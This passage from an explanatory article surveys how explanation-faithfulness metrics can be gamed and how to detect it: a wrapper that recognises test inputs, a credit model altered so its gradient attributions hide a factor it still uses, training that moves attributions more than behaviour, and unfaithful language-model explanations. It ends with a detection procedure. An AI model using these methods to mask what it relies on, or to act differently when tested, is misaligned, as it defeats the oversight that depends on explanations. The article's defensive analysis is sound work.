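Such a wrapper can leave ordinary decisions unchanged only if the inputs it alters don't occur in ordinary use, which is true of fragments of film reviews. In the credit model, the bank could make {A, B} look better by returning a score of 0 whenever only delinquency and inquiries are present. This would raise the pair's comprehensiveness from 4 to 9.5. But some real customers have only those two factors, and the bank would now score them 0 instead of 5.5 and approve them.

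The wrapper needs a new detector for each combination of model and explainer, so it requires control of both. The experiment therefore doesn't undermine the use of these metrics to compare explainers on a fixed, trusted model, although that model may still produce odd outputs on fragments.

### Training the model towards the wanted attributions

A developer can also change the model openly. In explanation-guided learning, she adds a second term to the model's training loss,

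$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(f(x), y) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{EGL}},$$

where the first term rewards correct predictions and the second rewards using, or appearing to use, the evidence that people marked. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether this changes what a model relies on or only its attributions.

They placed pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and added a shortcut to the training images. It was a coloured patch, a background typical of the class, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the correct class with a probability of up to 95%. They then measured accuracy on images where the shortcut was random. They compared four objectives:

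- training on images that show only the object;
- training the model to be unsure when the object is covered;
- penalising attribution outside the object;
- rewarding attributions that match the object's outline.

Training on the object alone changed behaviour most, raising accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. For patches and strongly correlated backgrounds, the network also became better at classifying the object alone and worse at classifying images from the shortcut alone. This training helped less with the colour cast, because removing the background leaves the cast on the object.

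The two attribution-targeting objectives increased the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 points but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Even these accuracy gains may be slightly inflated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose $\lambda$ based on accuracy on the same test with random shortcuts.

The attributions therefore changed more than the model's behaviour did, and a comparison of explainers supports this. Attributions from gradient-based methods moved onto the object most consistently, and the training loss also used gradients. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which query the model on altered inputs, showed weaker and less consistent changes.

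A small change to the credit model shows how far the two can separate. Replace the term $3C$ with

$$3C - \frac{3}{2\pi}\sin(2\pi C).$$

Every application has $C = 0$ or $C = 1$, where the new term equals 0 or 3, just as before, so no customer's score changes. But the new term's slope, $3 - 3\cos(2\pi C)$, is zero at both points. The gradient attribution to delinquency is therefore zero for every customer, although removing delinquency still lowers the refused applicant's score by 3. A bank that penalised this attribution could reduce the penalty to zero without changing any decision. Ordinary training needn't find such a solution, but the penalty doesn't rule it out.

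Dembinsky and colleagues also measured fidelity, their term for faithfulness, by comparing the effect of removing the most relevant pixels first with that of removing the least relevant first. With strongly correlated backgrounds, training on the object alone improved accuracy and reliance on the object but lowered the fidelity of all six explainers. Using all four objectives together on the strongest patch shortcut gave a similar result. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that in the patch case, the attributions had moved further towards the object than the model had.

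The fidelity test may also have shown a smaller gap between the two removal orders because it filled removed pixels with a flat value. A network trained on objects against a flat background may be less affected by this filling, whichever pixels are removed first, which would narrow the gap even if the attributions were just as accurate. A version of the test that used random noise gave similar results, so this is unlikely to be the full explanation.

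The uncertainty objective resembles the wrapper Hsia and colleagues used, because it teaches the network what to output when a tester covers the important region. A developer could use it in good faith and still raise the removal scores of any explainer that highlights the object. It rarely improved accuracy in these experiments.

### Matching an explanation to an answer

Language models can explain their answers in words, but the explanation may depend on different parts of the prompt from the answer. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, tried to reduce this difference by training:

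1. The model answers a multiple-choice question and then generates five explanations of its answer.
2. LIME, or a form of Integrated Gradients, attributes the answer and each explanation to the words of the prompt.
3. A rank correlation measures how closely each explanation's attribution matches the answer's.
4. The explanations with the highest and lowest correlations form a pair, and training makes the model favour the better one. This technique is called direct preference optimisation.

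The table gives the average correlation on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, using LIME.

| Model | Before training | Trained model explains the original's answers | Trained model answers and explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.182 | 0.202 | 0.206 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.225 | 0.227 | 0.247 |

For the larger model, most of the gain remains when the original model gives the answers, so the explanations themselves have moved closer to those answers by LIME's measure. For the smaller model, almost all of the gain disappears. Its gain came mainly from training a new model whose answers and explanations agree better, which doesn't help anyone who wants to understand the original. Accuracy changed little for either model. All of the correlations are low, so even after training, the word rankings for explanations and answers mostly don't match.

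Some gains transferred to other data. After training on school science questions, the larger model's correlation on a different common-sense dataset rose from 0.195 to 0.217. But when the original model gave the answers, the correlation fell to 0.188.

The gains didn't transfer between attribution methods. Models trained with Integrated Gradients showed almost no improvement when the correlation was measured using LIME. Admoni and colleagues argue that this isn't a sign of gaming. Their reasons are that the two methods define importance differently and that cosine similarity, which they hadn't trained on, also improved by up to 92.8%. But that 92.8% is a rise from about 0.011 to 0.021. Cosine similarity also compares the same attribution vectors as the rank correlation, so any errors in those vectors affect both.

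The two attribution methods also ranked the explanations differently. Their top explanation was the same about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement, but with five explanations, random rankings would give the same figures. The training pairs therefore depend heavily on the choice of attribution method. The results support a claim about consistency as LIME measures it. A broader claim about faithfulness would need a test that doesn't use LIME, such as changing the words an explanation relies on and checking whether the answer changes.

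### Models with built-in attributions

Some researchers respond to these problems by building attributions into the model. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, argue that post-hoc methods try to recover attributions that most models never contained. Their networks, called PiNets, first compute a coefficient $\pi_i(x)$ for each feature and then add up the products to make the prediction:

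$$\hat y = a + \sum_i \pi_i(x)\,z_i .$$

People can interpret the features $z_i$, such as pixels or the fields of a form. The coefficients produce the output, so a developer can't replace them with more attractive ones without changing the prediction, unless the changes cancel out.

This guarantee covers only the final sum. For the refused applicant, a coefficient of 9.5 for delinquency and 0 for everything else would reproduce her score exactly. But each coefficient can depend on the whole record. If correcting her utilisation lowered the delinquency coefficient to 5.5, utilisation would affect the score even though its own coefficient was 0.

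Lobet and Chiaromonte found a similar failure in a network trained to detect triangles in images of simple shapes. The decoder is the part of the network that produces the coefficients. When it was poorly chosen, the predictions were accurate, but the attributions located the triangles hardly better than chance. The attributions were much better with a decoder that preserved the layout of the image. PiNets took about twice as long to train as ordinary networks, but producing their attributions afterwards took almost no extra computation.

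In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model. Their company, Guide Labs, trained it by hiding random words and having the model restore them. Removing a word for a test therefore produces a familiar kind of input, which addresses the off-distribution problem. The model also passes its internal representation through a layer of named concepts, so each output score is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder.

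The interpretable design required the company to label its training data with more than 33,000 concepts. The concept layer accounts for 4% of the parameters. In experiments over a thousandfold range of computing power, it caused a small loss of efficiency that didn't grow with scale. On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average for similar open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The difference in computing power makes it hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the interpretable design. These are also the developer's own results, so an independent test would be more convincing.

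Training a model on masked text doesn't settle what an attribution should mean. Steerling-8B attributes an output to a word by hiding that word and measuring how the output changes. Because this hides only one word at a time, it still gives no credit to either of two words when one alone would be enough to produce the output. The model has also learned to infer hidden words from their context, so it may restore some of the information the test was meant to remove.

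Built-in attributions make the most sense for a new system whose developer can accept these drawbacks and knows which questions users will ask. They don't help a bank explain a decision made by a model it already uses.

### When optimising a score is legitimate

Hsia and colleagues argue that optimising a metric within the rules isn't gaming, because benchmarks are meant to encourage optimisation. Efforts to reduce errors on ImageNet, for example, led to real advances in computer vision. In their view, a metric that people can raise without improving anything is a bad benchmark, and researchers should replace it rather than stop optimising metrics. They point to privacy research, which rejected several definitions before settling on a rigorous one.

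This is right when the objective closely matches the claim. If the refused applicant wants to know what would happen if the bank corrected one entry, minimising infidelity over single corrections gives the single-removal vector, which answers her question exactly. Further optimisation cannot improve the score at the expense of the claim. The tuned deletion order went wrong because the bank optimised a sequence of removals and then read the result as a ranking of importance.

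Better results on tests that weren't used in the optimisation are further evidence of a real gain. The blends that Decker and colleagues optimised still scored highest when the replacement values changed, and training on the object alone made image classifiers more accurate when the shortcut stopped working. This gain in accuracy doesn't depend on any attribution method, so it is strong evidence that the classifiers' behaviour improved, even though fidelity sometimes fell.

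### A procedure for detecting harm

Before adapting anything, the developer should save the original model and attributions and write down the claim. She can then run these checks on inputs she didn't use for tuning or training.

1. **Compare with the untuned version.** Score the old and new attributions on both the old and new models, if the model has changed. If the old attributions gain as much as the new ones from switching to the new model, the gain came from the model. The wrapper would fail this check, because the same attention highlights score 0.18 on the original model and 0.89 on the wrapped one. Also compare the two models' outputs. If they agree on ordinary inputs but differ on altered ones, the new model may have learned to recognise the test.

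2. **Adapt random attributions too.** Put random attributions through the same process, with the same number of selected features and the same shape of region. If their scores approach those of the real method, most of the improvement comes from the process and not from finding the right features. The wrapped random highlights, at 0.65, would reveal this.

3. **Repeat the adaptation on a randomised model.** Replace the model's weights with random ones and tune or train the explainer again from the start. If it still produces much the same attributions, they probably come from the data, the annotations or the objective instead of the model. As in any randomisation test, compare unscaled values over many inputs.

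4. **Plant features.** Train a copy of the model on data with an added cue, such as a coloured patch, and confirm that changing the cue changes the output. Then apply the adaptation. If the attribution no longer shows the cue but the output still depends on it, the adaptation has hidden something the model uses. The altered delinquency term would fail in this way under the gradient. Also add a feature that the model demonstrably ignores, which should receive no importance.

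5. **Check for a code.** If the explainer selects features, show a separate predictor which features it selected but not their values. If the predictor can still work out the model's output, the selection itself carries the answer. The developer shouldn't then use the ability to predict the output from the selection as evidence of faithfulness.

6. **Run held-out tests from another family.** If the developer tuned the attribution on a test that removes important features, she should also try one that keeps them or one that checks the predicted size of each change. A large gain on the target and a result worse than random elsewhere suggests that the ranking exploits the metric. The tuned deletion order shows this pattern, since it is the best possible on deletion but below average on insertion.

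The last check needs the most care, because an attribution can fail a test simply by being tested on a different claim. Before seeing any results, the developer should choose a held-out test that the attribution must pass if her claim is true. For the refused applicant, that could mean correcting each entry in records the bank hasn't used for tuning and comparing the resulting changes with the predicted ones. If the tuned attribution predicts these changes less accurately than the untuned one, the bank should go back to the untuned one, even if tuning improved the score it was meant to optimise.
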